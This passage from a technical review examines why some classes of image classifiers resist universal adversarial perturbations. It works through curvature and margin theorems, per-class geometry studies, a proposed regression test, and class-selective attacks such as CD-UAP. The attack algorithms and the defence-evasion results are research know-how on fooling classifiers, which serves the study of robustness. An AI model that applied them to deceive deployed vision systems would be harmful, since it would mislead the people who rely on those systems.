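| 1 | −0.5 (bends away) | none |

The input in the fourth row is four times as far from the boundary as the one in the second row, yet a much shorter sideways step moves it across. An attack tailored to each input would fool the second-row input more easily, because that input needs a step of only 1 instead of 4. A ranking of classes under image-specific attacks, such as the one by Kotyan and Vargas on CIFAR-10, may therefore change under a universal perturbation.

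Real perturbations are rarely exactly sideways. If a perturbation moves the input a distance s towards the boundary and t sideways, the input crosses when s + kt²/2 ≥ r. With r = 1 and k = 0.5, an input pushed 0.5 away from the boundary must also move 2.45 sideways to cross, compared with 2 when s = 0.

### The theorem for curved boundaries

The curved theorem turns this picture into a guarantee for many inputs at once. Let i be the label of x and j the class across the boundary, and let F = fⱼ − fᵢ be the difference between their scores. At the nearest boundary point, z = x + r(x), let g be the length of the gradient of F and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The model assumes that a perturbation v of length at most ρ changes the label whenever

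(v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + g r·(v − r) ≥ 0,

where r is short for r(x). (The paper prints this inequality with the opposite sign, but its proof uses this one.)

The theorem also needs a subspace S of m dimensions in which the boundary bends towards nearly every input. Draw a random direction v from S and consider the plane that contains r(x) and v. With probability at least 1 − β, every vector u in this plane must satisfy

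uᵀHu / g ≥ κ‖u‖²,

where κ > 0 sets the minimum amount of bending. Under the model, this confines the region around x, within that plane, to a circle of radius 1/(2κ). In the parabola example, it corresponds to k = 2κ. (The paper's drawing gives the radius as 1/κ, because its quadratic formula leaves out the usual factor of ½. This affects only the constants.)

If both conditions hold with

ρ = (1/κ)√(2 log(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ,

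then some v of length at most ρ has a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ − β.

The term 1/√κ is the sideways step from the example, √(2r/k), with r = 1 and k = 2κ. The other term allows for random vectors that lean away from the boundary. They lean less in a subspace with more dimensions, so this term shrinks as m grows. Extra dimensions therefore help the attacker if the boundary bends towards the inputs in those dimensions too, whereas they raise the required length in the theorem for flat boundaries. The curved case also avoids the sign problem, because a boundary that bends towards an input does so on both sides.

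With m = 50 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed length is about 3.4 margins for k = 0.5 and about 45 margins for k = 0.02. The argument holds for any set of inputs that meets the conditions, so we can apply it to one class at a time. Random vectors from S that are 3.4 margins long would then fool the classifier on most of a class with strong shared bending (k = 0.5). For a class with weak shared bending (k = 0.02), the vectors would need to be about 13 times as long to have the same guarantee.

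A class with a flat boundary may still be vulnerable without this guarantee, because its margin may be tiny or its boundary may lie directly in the perturbation's direction. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review that Moosavi-Dezfooli co-wrote, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out that curved boundaries are not necessarily easier to attack than flat ones. Vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, and curvature matters because it changes that distance in the direction of the perturbation.

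### Bends that recur and bends that don't

To see the effect of sharing a curved direction, suppose the boundary near each input of a class has a curvature of 0.5 in one direction and is flat in all others, with a margin of 1. If the curved direction is the same for all inputs, a sideways push of length 2 fools the classifier on the whole class. If every input has its own random curved direction in 3,072 dimensions, only about 1/55 of a shared push lies along a typical input's curved direction, so the push has to be about 111 long. If the directions vary within a common subspace of 50 dimensions, the push has to be about 14 long.

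The boundary has the same total curvature in all three cases, so they are equally intricate by that measure. The boundary claim should therefore be narrowed to say that intricacy makes a class easier to fool with a universal perturbation only if the same bends towards the inputs recur around many members of the class. Bends that differ from one input to the next can make a class vulnerable to image-specific attacks but leave it resistant to a universal one. The plane fits on MNIST can't distinguish the two kinds of bend, because both make a plane fit badly.

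### Curvature in trained networks

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* reports the curvature of the decision boundary around 1,000 validation images from CIFAR-10 for two networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network (NiN). At the boundary point nearest to each image, most directions were almost flat. A few were strongly curved, more often away from the image than towards it. The sign of the average curvature distinguished original images from adversarially perturbed ones in 93–97% of cases. If the boundary near natural images mostly curves away from them, images in a class with a more curved boundary could even be harder to move across it with a sideways perturbation.

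The same study tested whether images share their curved directions. It extracted the main ones from 100 training images and found that curvature near 1,000 unseen images was much higher along these directions than along random ones. The first 200 shared directions span a subspace with about 6.5% of the input space's dimensions. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise inside this subspace than outside it. The subspace also contained about 60–64% of the length of a typical adversarial perturbation, compared with 25% for random noise and 9–10% for the difference between two images.

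The last figure is relevant to the claim about spread because the network hardly reacts to most of the pixel differences between photographs. A class whose images look very different could therefore have a large spread in pixel space without being any more scattered in the directions that decide its label.

These 200 directions include bends of both signs. For the curved theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for positive curvature by averaging the Hessians at the boundary points of 100 training images and keeping the directions with the largest positive values. On unseen images, LeNet's boundary still bent towards the image in most directions of the resulting subspace, as long as the subspace had few enough dimensions. Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of the validation images, even though they were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it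 on most images. The original step-by-step algorithm had a comparable fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of normals fooled LeNet less often, so shared normals alone don't account for the result.

They also found that perturbations from the step-by-step algorithm, which doesn't use curvature, pointed in directions of strong positive curvature for LeNet and CaffeNet, while the boundary looked almost flat in random directions. Directions computed from CaffeNet were mostly positively curved for VGG-16 too. This may partly explain why the same images tend to survive attacks on different networks, but nobody has compared the curvature around those images with the curvature around others.

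None of these measurements is broken down by class. The 100 training images include about ten from each CIFAR-10 class, and the averages could hide a class whose boundary bends in other directions. The 15% of images that resisted the random vectors could be spread evenly over the ten classes or consist of one entire class and half of another.

The result also depends on the space in which we measure curvature. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) examined random networks whose boundary is perfectly flat in the last layer. Traced back to the input, some of its curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers. A class can thus have the simplest possible boundary in feature space and a highly curved one in pixels. (How the data of a class curve in feature space is a separate matter from how its boundary does.)

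Even in input space, curvature is an approximation for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces, so the curvature is zero within each piece and undefined at the edges. Researchers therefore estimate curvature by comparing gradients a small distance apart, which in effect smooths the boundary.

### Curved directions for each class

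In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) searched each class for directions along which its decision boundary curves. For a class such as "frog", they took all images that the network assigned to other classes and moved each one to its nearest boundary with "frog". There they computed the Hessian of the difference between the frog score and the score of the image's own class. They then averaged the Hessians and computed the eigenvectors of the average. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the boundary around "frog" bends along it.

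Where the value is positive, the boundary bends towards images outside the frog class, so pushing those images along that direction should make the classifier label them as frogs. A negative value means the boundary bends towards the frog images, so a push should make the classifier label them as something else. Pushes along flat directions should not change the label.

The class scores behaved as predicted. Adding a mild pattern of diamond-shaped stripes made NiN classify a deer as a frog, and the same pattern worked on almost any other image. Another pattern made it classify frogs as something else. Subtracting a pattern usually had much the same effect as adding it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this is because contrast often flips in nature. For example, a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. Moving an image along flat directions left the scores unchanged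 over a wide range.

When they plotted the frog score against the length of the push, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score was approximately a sum,

G(component of the image along the direction) + H(everything else in the image),

for some functions G and H. A pattern therefore changes the frog score in a similar way for most images, whatever else they show. Whether a given image becomes a frog then depends largely on how far its frog score was behind to begin with. If a pattern raises the frog score by 5 relative to the others, it captures a deer that is 2 behind but not a truck that is 10 behind. On this account, "truck" resists because of its large gap, which is a kind of margin, and the curved directions are a property of "frog", not of "truck".

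Jetley and colleagues think that this also explains dominant labels, because particular directions favour particular classes. The speech results fit this explanation.

However, each class also has directions that push its own images out of the class, and a shared perturbation of limited size can't move images equally far along all of them. Images might keep their labels if the perturbation moves them only slightly along their class's directions. Jetley and colleagues plotted the scores for randomly chosen target classes but didn't compare how easily images of different classes change label, so their results don't settle whether the gap or the direction matters more.

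### Removing the directions that attacks use

Jetley and colleagues tested what a network would lose if the few directions that universal perturbations may exploit were removed from every input. They projected images onto subspaces built from the most curved or the flattest directions for each class, discarding the rest of each image. In many cases, a relatively small number of curved directions was enough to preserve most of the network's normal accuracy, and the sign of the curvature hardly mattered. The flattest directions were much less useful.

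Jetley and colleagues found that attacks relied on the same directions as the classifier. The subspaces that supported high accuracy also contained most of the length of universal and image-specific perturbations. When they restricted an image-specific attack to a given subspace, it found short perturbations only if the subspace was useful for recognising images.

They also tried a practical defence on AlexNet, shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again to remove fine detail. The perturbations were image-specific, made for the network without the resizing step, and then scaled up:

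| Width after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy without an attack | Fooling rate, original perturbations | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels made two thirds of the attacks fail and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. But perturbations five times as large, still small compared with the images, fooled the network on 94% of images. An attack that took the resizing into account was as effective as the original had been before the defence, without enlarging the perturbation. The defence had mostly removed the part of the perturbation that the attacker had optimised for a different network.

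A class can resist universal perturbations for the same reason that the network recognises it poorly. If a network makes little use of the directions that identify a class, a perturbation along them will change few labels, but the network will also recognise few of that class's images. This is another reason to compare fooling rates only among classes with similar accuracy.

In another experiment, they replaced the curved directions with the main directions of ordinary image-specific perturbations, which reflect the slope of the scores rather than their curvature. The accuracy results were almost the same. The scores apparently also change fastest in the directions in which the boundary bends, so steepness alone could explain a correlation between curvature and vulnerability.

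### Bounds from margin and alignment

Dohmatob and colleagues consider a two-class classifier with a function f that is positive on the class under attack, and they base their theory on the gradient of f. They estimate the margin of an input x as m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which is the exact distance to the boundary if the boundary is flat. The input's alignment with a perturbation is the absolute cosine of the angle between the perturbation and ∇f(x).

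Suppose that the alignment is at least a for a share 1 − δ of the class, and that the gradient is at least b long for a share 1 − γ. If the gradient changes by no more than θ within a distance R of any input, then for a perturbation of length e ≤ R,

fooling rate ≥ P( m(x) ≤ (a − θ/b)e ) − δ − γ,

provided a > θ/b. The attacker may choose between adding and subtracting the perturbation for each input, as in the flat theorem.

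They also proved a limit in the other direction. If f is convex and the alignment is never more than a, then

fooling rate ≤ P( m(x) ≤ ae ).

Explaining resistance requires an upper limit, which is rare in this literature. Convexity of f means that the attacker's target region is convex, so the boundary is flat or bends away from the class under attack. A sideways push then does not help the attacker, and only margin and alignment matter.

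When the boundary is flat and the alignment is the same for all inputs, the two bounds coincide and give the exact fooling rate. Suppose two classes have the same spread and boundary shape, both have margins as in Model 2 (μ = 2, s = 1), and the perturbation has length 4. If the alignment is 0.5 for one class and 0.1 for the other, the fooling rates are 49% and 3%. The second class is strongly resistant only because its boundary is oriented differently relative to the perturbation.

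Here a rapidly changing gradient weakens the guarantee because θ reduces the effective alignment, which is nearly the reverse of curvature's role in the curved theorem. A second version of the bound assumes a limit on how fast the gradient can change, and the higher that limit is, the shorter the perturbations must be for the bound to hold. Both bounds must cover the worse case because they include no information about whether the boundary bends towards the inputs or away from them. The curved theorem assumes that it bends towards them, so the bending helps perturbations reach the boundary.

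Dohmatob and colleagues criticize the earlier theory because its conditions refer to the closest boundary point of every input, which is hard to find in practice, and because its perturbations have to come from a subspace that is aligned with the gradients for nearly all inputs. The first criticism is fair for both theorems, as attacks only approximate the closest point. The second applies to the flat theorem but not the curved one, which assumes only that the boundary bends towards the inputs throughout the subspace and makes no assumption about the normals.

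Their own quantities are easier to measure. They calculated the gradient directions for 1,000 examples, took the direction these had most in common, and used it as a universal perturbation on new examples. In networks trained on MNIST, the fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation's length and stayed above the predicted minimum. The bounds also held in experiments with an adversarially trained network and with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The proofs cover only two-class networks whose weights are random or have stayed close to their initial values, so they don't apply to these fully trained networks.

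Researchers could measure margins and alignments separately for every class. If those two quantities predicted the class-wise fooling rates well, the shape of the boundary would have little left to explain. Classes with much higher rates than predicted would be good places to look for shared positive curvature.

### How many inputs lie near the boundary

An intricate boundary could also make a class vulnerable simply by passing close to more of its inputs. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, have developed a theory of this effect. They define the boundary susceptibility of a classifier f as

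B(r) = P( some input within distance r of X has a different label from X ),

where X is a random input. For any classifier with two classes, they proved that

½(E₀ + B(r)) ≤ E(r) ≤ E₀ + B(r).

Here E₀ is the ordinary error rate minus the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve without an attack. E(r) is the error rate under the worst attack of size r, minus the same minimum. E(r) therefore equals E₀ plus the share of inputs near the classifier's boundary, to within a factor of two.

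They then asked how small this damage can be for the best possible classifier. The answer depends on p(x), the probability that an input at x belongs to the first of the two classes. If p(x) wiggles around ½, a classifier can either ignore a wiggle and mislabel inputs inside it, or follow the wiggle and leave inputs near its edges exposed. Each wiggle of width h adds unavoidable damage at least proportional to the smaller of hˢ⁺¹ and r, where s measures how smoothly p changes in its roughest direction, so the total is large when there are many wiggles.

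With unlimited data, the worst-case damage grows in proportion to

r^(s(1 + q)/(s + 1)) when qs < 1, and to r when qs > 1,

where a larger q means that fewer inputs have p(x) near ½. (At qs = 1 it is also r, with an extra logarithmic factor if s > 1.) For an attack of size 0.01 and q = 1, this gives 0.046 for a rough p with s = 0.5 and 0.01 for a smooth one with s = 2, leaving out constants. Smoothness in the other directions doesn't change the rate. Even with limited data, it only helps the classifier learn faster.

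This is the best theoretical support for the boundary claim so far, since it shows that fine structure has a disadvantage that no classifier can avoid. But a more intricate boundary between two classes has more inputs from both classes close to it, so intricacy alone doesn't explain why one class resists and the other doesn't. The difference has to come from the share of each class's inputs that lies near the boundary. In Model 1, for example, the smaller of two classes separated by a flat boundary has the larger share of its inputs near it.

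With more than two classes, some can have more intricate boundaries than others. We can define a class's susceptibility as the share of its inputs within distance r of a boundary. No perturbation of length r, universal or not, can fool more than this share of the class, so a class with low susceptibility is certain to resist.

High susceptibility doesn't make a class vulnerable to a universal perturbation, because in this theory, as in the isoperimetric bounds, the attacker can choose a different direction for each input. Zhang, Peng and Yang leave open whether susceptibility helps explain why neural networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others.

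## Measuring the shape of class regions and the spread of class data

The experiments on curved boundaries averaged their measurements over all classes, so they can't show whether resistant classes have a different geometry from vulnerable ones. A few studies have measured geometry one class at a time, but most of them compare it with ordinary accuracy rather than with resistance to a universal perturbation.

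### Distances between five classes

In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar and colleagues used the length of a perturbation as a distance between class regions. They chose five ImageNet classes, all means of transport, and made a perturbation for every ordered pair. Each perturbation had no size limit and had to turn 95% of the 965 training images of the source class into the target class. These are the average Euclidean lengths over three runs on the network MobileNet-V2, with the average for each source class in the last column:

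| Source class | To space shuttle | To steam locomotive | To airship | To school bus | To lifeboat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | – | 4,364 | 4,118 | 4,679 | 5,039 | 4,550 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,407 | – | 4,955 | 5,845 | 5,680 | 5,472 |
| Airship | 3,586 | 3,993 | – | 3,930 | 3,938 | 3,862 |
| School bus | 7,449 | 6,323 | 6,587 | – | 5,977 | 6,584 |
| Lifeboat | 5,200 | 5,173 | 5,122 | 5,691 | – | 5,296 |

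The perturbations range from roughly the usual size limit for universal perturbations on ImageNet (a length of about 3,880) to twice that limit.

The lengths are far from symmetric. Turning school buses into airships takes a length of 6,587, but turning airships into school buses takes only 3,930. Akhtar and colleagues hypothesized from the low values for airships that the class occupies a blob-like region. They proposed that school buses occupy a "relatively flat but well-spread region", which lies further from the space shuttle than from the lifeboat. If they are right, the widely spread class is harder to move, which is the opposite of the conjecture.

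However, the lengths mostly reflect how hard it is to move nearly all of a class anywhere, and depend little on the destination. The source class alone accounts for about 87% of the variance in the table. The lengths therefore don't behave like distances between regions. School buses need a longer push to become space shuttles than to become lifeboats, but space shuttles need a shorter push (4,679) than lifeboats (5,691) to become school buses.

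A single length also cannot separate a large margin from a large spread. If the boundary is flat and the margins are Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation s, a push straight at the boundary fools 95% of the class at length μ + 1.64s. The averages for airships and school buses, 3,862 and 6,584, fit two classes with the same standard deviation of 500 and mean margins of about 3,040 and 5,760. They fit equally well if both classes have a mean margin of 3,000 and the standard deviations are about 520 and 2,180. School buses are more spread out only in the second case. Recording the length that fools half of each class would distinguish the two cases, because that length equals the mean margin.

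The algorithm also does not search for the shortest perturbation. It adds steps until it reaches 95%, and it chooses them partly to keep images of other classes from receiving the target label. Avoiding this effect on other classes may make the perturbation longer.

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded the most common wrong label at each stage. Before reaching the target class, images were mostly classified as other means of transport, except when the target was the school bus. They took this exception as further evidence of a well-spread region. But these labels show only which regions lie along the algorithm's route, and a different route could pass through others.

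Results on other networks give some support to the finding that airships are easy to move. Perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 15 made four networks classify 84–92% of unseen airship images as school buses. On each network, this rate was above the average for ten pairs of classes, which ranged from 71.0% to 86.4% across the networks. But each pair had a different target class, so the school bus may simply be an easy target.

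### Curvature of class data and clean accuracy

Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs*, measured class data instead of class regions. They wanted to know why networks recognise some classes better than others even when every class has the same number of training images. The feature vectors of a class at one layer form a cloud of points, and they defined measures of the cloud's volume, its separation from other clouds and its curvature.

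Their volume measures spread as defined here, because it describes the examples rather than the decision region. It is ½ log₂ det(I + C), where C is the covariance matrix of the features. A direction in which the features have variance 3 adds 1 to the volume, and a direction with no variance adds nothing.

To estimate the curvature at a point of the cloud, they take its 40 nearest neighbours from the same class and find the main directions in which these are scattered. The directions with the most variance define a flat surface through the point. The direction with the least variance, leaving out those with none, serves as the surface's normal. They then fit a quadratic function to the neighbours' heights above the surface,

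height ≈ ½ Σ θₐᵦ oₐoᵦ,

where oₐ is a neighbour's position along direction a. The determinant of the matrix θ is the Gaussian curvature at that point, and its average over all points is the curvature of the class. For a sphere of radius r in three dimensions, θ has 1/r twice on its diagonal, so the curvature is 1/r².

Ma and colleagues tested the estimator on two-dimensional surfaces, and its value rose as they bent the surface more. Real features are harder to fit because 40 neighbours can be scattered in nearly 40 directions, and a quadratic function of 38 variables has 741 coefficients. Unless an extra step reduces the number of dimensions first, the fit has far more unknowns than data points, and many different surfaces fit perfectly. A determinant is also an odd summary of bending because it multiplies the curvatures in all directions. A cylinder, for example, has a Gaussian curvature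 of zero however tightly it bends around its axis, because it is straight along its length.

They trained 13 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On all three datasets, classes with higher curvature in the last hidden layer tended to have lower accuracy. CIFAR-100 provides the strongest evidence because all 13 networks showed a pronounced negative correlation across its 100 classes. With that many classes, a correlation of 0.2 is significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.63 for ten classes. However, the 13 networks are not independent tests, since they were all trained on the same classes and images.

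The correlations were also negative at layers one third and two thirds of the way through the networks, but only measurements at the last hidden layer predicted accuracy reliably. Decision regions in that layer all have flat sides, so a boundary can't bend around a curved cloud of points and may cut off part of it. This would explain why curved classes are harder to recognise. During training on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, the link between separation and accuracy weakened while the link between curvature and accuracy grew stronger.

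Ma and colleagues also changed the curvature by adding a training penalty for curvature and for differences in curvature between classes. With the penalty, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.6% to 77.1%, and VGG-16's on ImageNet rose from 71.6% to 72.7%. Accuracy also differed less between classes. This is better evidence than the correlations that curvature affects accuracy, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the features.

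All these results concern accuracy on unperturbed images. A class can have low accuracy and still resist a universal perturbation, as "unknown" did in the speech experiments when it was dominant. The study also measured the curvature of a class's data rather than of its decision boundary, so it does not directly support the boundary claim.

### Spread matters in some directions

The most direct per-class measurements of spread come from Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. They define a class's radius as the typical distance between an example's features and the class mean, divided by the length of the mean. Their classifier simply compares each image's features with the directions of the 1,000 ImageNet class means. With features from DINOv3, a seven-billion-parameter vision model, it was 85.5% accurate on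 average.

Classes with a larger radius tended to have lower accuracy, but radius was a poor predictor of any individual class's accuracy. Among 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

Avidan and colleagues traced the difference to the direction of the spread. They randomly rotated all the examples in each class around the class mean. This preserved the class's mean, its radius and the distances between its examples, but the examples no longer spread preferentially towards the means of other classes. Average accuracy rose to 100%.

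A rough calculation from their averages shows why the effect is so large. The average class outscores its hardest rival by 0.71, in units of the length of the class mean. This lead has a standard deviation of about 0.40 across examples, so the rival is only 1.8 standard deviations away. A random rotation distributes the same spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 and puts the rival 25 standard deviations away.

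Only a few rivals matter for each class. When the network chose only between a class and its six strongest rivals, its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of its accuracy with all 1,000 classes. The leopard's rivals included the snow leopard and the jaguar, and the king crab's included the plate. A theory that combines the radius with the spread towards the true class and 20 rivals predicted class accuracy with a correlation of 0.95, using one fitted constant for the whole network. The same pattern appeared in networks for images, sound and text. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 language model, the average radius even grew from 1.98 to 2.20, while accuracy rose from 41% to 57%.

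Given this result, a test of the spread claim should focus on spread towards the dominant class, because a universal perturbation pushes most images towards that class. Leopard images may be widely scattered towards jaguars but hardly at all towards brain coral, the dominant class in one of the experiments on VGG-16. Their total spread, and even their spread towards their usual competing classes, could then be a poor guide to how many of them the perturbation fools.

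*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared spread with robustness across datasets rather than across classes. Its three image datasets had the same image dimensions and the same numbers of classes and samples, but different ratios of the distance between classes to the distance within them. Classifiers were more robust on the datasets with a higher ratio. Since the ratio rises both when classes move apart and when they become tighter, the comparison can't separate the effect of spread from that of distance between classes.

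### Geometry under distribution shift and attack

Three studies from 2026 relate feature geometry to performance on altered images, but none compares classes within the same network.

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) examined checkpoints from a ResNet-18's training on CIFAR-10. For each class, they built a graph that links two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in feature space. They calculated the graph's spectral complexity, which is higher when many alternative paths connect the images. They also calculated its Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which is positive when the neighbourhoods of two linked images are closer together than the images themselves.

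Versions with lower complexity and higher curvature were more accurate under distribution shift (on new or corrupted images). The rank correlations with accuracy were −0.88 for complexity and 0.68 for curvature. But accuracy correlated at least as strongly with the average length of the feature vectors (−0.91) and with a measure of how unevenly they spread over different directions (0.93). Accuracy and all these quantities change during training, which may account for much of the correlation. Choosing a version by curvature alone gave the one from epoch 60, with an accuracy of 71.25%, while the best version, from epoch 199, reached 89.75%.

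Hazratian and Zia repeated the analysis for each class. Geometry predicted accuracy well for some classes, especially those with visually diverse images, and less well for others. Because this analysis tracks how each class's robustness changes with its own geometry during training, it doesn't show whether classes with a certain geometry are more robust than others when training ends.

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after further training on ImageNet by different methods. They estimated the local dimension of each class from the distances between an image's features and their 20 nearest neighbours. In a patch of d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so faster growth means a higher dimension. They also compared the class means before and after attacks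 tailored to each image:

| Training method | Rise in local dimension under attack | Cosine between clean and attacked class means | ImageNet accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.5 | 0.48 | 0.00% |
| WiSE-FT | 5.6 | 0.57 | 0.00% |
| TeCoA | 2.9 | 0.72 | 24.40% |
| GRACE | 2.5 | 0.85 | 25.44% |

TeCoA and GRACE both train on attacked images, and GRACE, which Chopra and colleagues developed, also penalises changes in the features directly. Both methods made the features more stable. GRACE scored clearly higher than TeCoA on the similarity of the class means, but its accuracy under attack was only one percentage point higher. Chopra and colleagues calculated the geometry for each class from 100 images, but published averages over all classes. They measured the geometry after the attack, so it may be a consequence of successful fooling rather than a cause.

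"Curvature" means something different in each of these studies. Ma and colleagues measured how much a cloud of points bends, and found lower accuracy in classes with high curvature. Hazratian and Zia measured how much neighbourhoods within the cloud overlap, and found higher accuracy in versions of a network with high curvature. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different quantities. Chopra and colleagues measured the curvature of the training loss as the network's weights change, which doesn't describe the shape of any class.

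Feature geometry can't simply replace a fooling rate, either. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on MNIST, 45 of them against one of three single-step attacks. They measured how much accuracy each defended network lost under the attack it had trained on, and how far the attacks moved its features. The networks that lost the least accuracy had the features that moved furthest, partly because the attack they had trained on was weak. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for another attack of the same nominal size.

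*CÆNL* (2026), a method for choosing which images people should label for training, uses the ratio of spread within classes to distance between class means. The paper notes that this ratio does not determine the classifier's boundary. Like other measurements on clean images, it also does not determine how the features respond to changes in the pixels. Two networks could assign identical features to every clean image, and so have identical spread and curvature, while one network's features change ten times as fast under a perturbation. A test of the conjecture therefore also needs margins measured in pixels.

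### The missing test

No study appears to have measured both the geometry of one network's classes and their resistance to a shared perturbation. The closest data are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues measured the curvature of the 100 classes, and *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* plots each class's accuracy with and without a perturbation made for that class. But the two studies trained their networks separately, and the second did not use a shared perturbation. Gupta and colleagues report fooling rates for 1,000 classes but no measurements of their spread or curvature.

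Such a study could use ImageNet and measure the following quantities for every class:

| Quantity | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Fooling rate | Share of correctly classified images that change label |
| Margin | Median length of the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label |
| Spread | Class radius, and the standard deviation of the features towards the dominant class |
| Boundary curvature | Bending towards the images, in the direction of the perturbation |
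| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on a separate set of images |
| Texture | Average entropy of the Fourier-transformed images |
| Dominance | Share of other classes' fooled images that receive this label |

With p as the fooling rate of class k under perturbation v, the regression would be

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·margin + β₂·spread + β₃·curvature + β₄·accuracy + β₅·texture + β₆·dominance + uₖ + wᵥ.

The term uₖ accounts for classes that are resistant for other reasons, and wᵥ accounts for perturbations that are strong in general. If the spread claim is correct, β₂ should be positive, and if the boundary claim is correct, β₃ should be positive. If both are near zero once margin is in the equation, geometry affects resistance only through distance.

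The study should use many perturbations, including ones that target different classes, because the speech results show that a class can be immune to one perturbation and vulnerable to another. A perturbation that fools 97% of images leaves hardly any differences between classes to explain, so perturbations sized to give an average fooling rate near 50% would be more informative. The study should also test several sizes, because the effect of data spread can change sign when the perturbation becomes longer than the mean margin.

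Controlling for margin and clean accuracy could hide a real effect of spread. A widely spread class may be easy to fool because many of its images have small margins, in which case holding margin constant removes the effect of spread. Clean accuracy raises the same problem, since it also depends on spread. The researchers should fit the equation with and without these two variables and report how β₂ and β₃ change.

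With a thousand classes, the study would have about an 88% chance of detecting, at the 5% level, a variable that explains 1% of the variance left unexplained by the other variables. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the variable would have to explain about 8% for a similar chance. Noise in the fooling rates reduces these chances, so 50 images per class are too few. Holding out 250 training images per class and adding them to the validation images would reduce the standard error of a class's fooling rate to about 3 percentage points.

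The rotation experiment by Avidan and colleagues suggests a way to test whether spread causes vulnerability, which a regression can't show. Researchers could measure the average displacement of the features under a universal perturbation, add it to the clean features of every image, and calculate the fooling rate of each class. They could then rotate each class around its mean and repeat the calculation. If the differences between classes largely disappeared, the direction in which each class is spread would explain them. If they remained, the positions of the class means would be the better explanation.

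## Changing which classes survive: selective attacks and class-wise training

If the size and shape of a class's region determined its resistance, the same classes would survive on a given network whatever the attacker's goal. Two lines of research are relevant, although neither was designed to test this. In one, researchers make perturbations that fool only the classes the attacker chooses. In the other, they retrain networks so that the vulnerable classes resist attacks.

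### One perturbation that fools only chosen classes

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, made a single perturbation, added to every image, that changes the labels of a chosen group of classes and disturbs the other classes as little as possible. Optimising the perturbation only on images from the chosen classes is not enough to protect the others. When they did this with five CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those classes and by 54 on the other 95.

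They therefore used an objective with two parts. For an image from a chosen class, the first part is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, with a minimum of zero. For an image from a spared class, the second part is a penalty that grows as the network loses confidence in the original label. The algorithm reduces the sum of the two parts, using equal numbers of chosen and spared images at each step. Because the first part stops at zero, pushing a fooled image further doesn't lower the sum, so the spared classes have more influence on the perturbation. With both parts, the five chosen classes lost 49 points and the others lost 17.

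The table shows accuracy before and after the attack in some of their experiments. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 10 out of 255 on the CIFAR datasets and 15 out of 255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Chosen classes | Accuracy on chosen classes | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer | 90.9% → 9.4% | 92.4% → 82.2% |
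| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | 92.4% → 12.3% | 90.9% → 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | five natural outdoor scenes | 79.0% → 8.2% | 69.8% → 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | five flowers | 76.4% → 42.6% | 69.9% → 49.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | three aircraft | 78.0% → 8.7% | 71.6% → 53.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | three space objects | 56.7% → 36.7% | 71.6% → 53.1% |

In the first two rows, the network stays the same, but the attacked and spared halves of CIFAR-10 are swapped. The half with dogs and trucks lost 10 points when spared and 80 when attacked, and the half with airplanes and birds lost 17 and 81. VGG-16 gave similar results. On both networks, each half lost 57 to 70 more points when attacked than when spared, while the two halves never differed by much more than 10 points when treated the same way.

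These averages can hide large accuracy losses in individual spared classes. In the aircraft attack on ImageNet, for example, about a quarter of the 997 spared classes could have lost all their accuracy.

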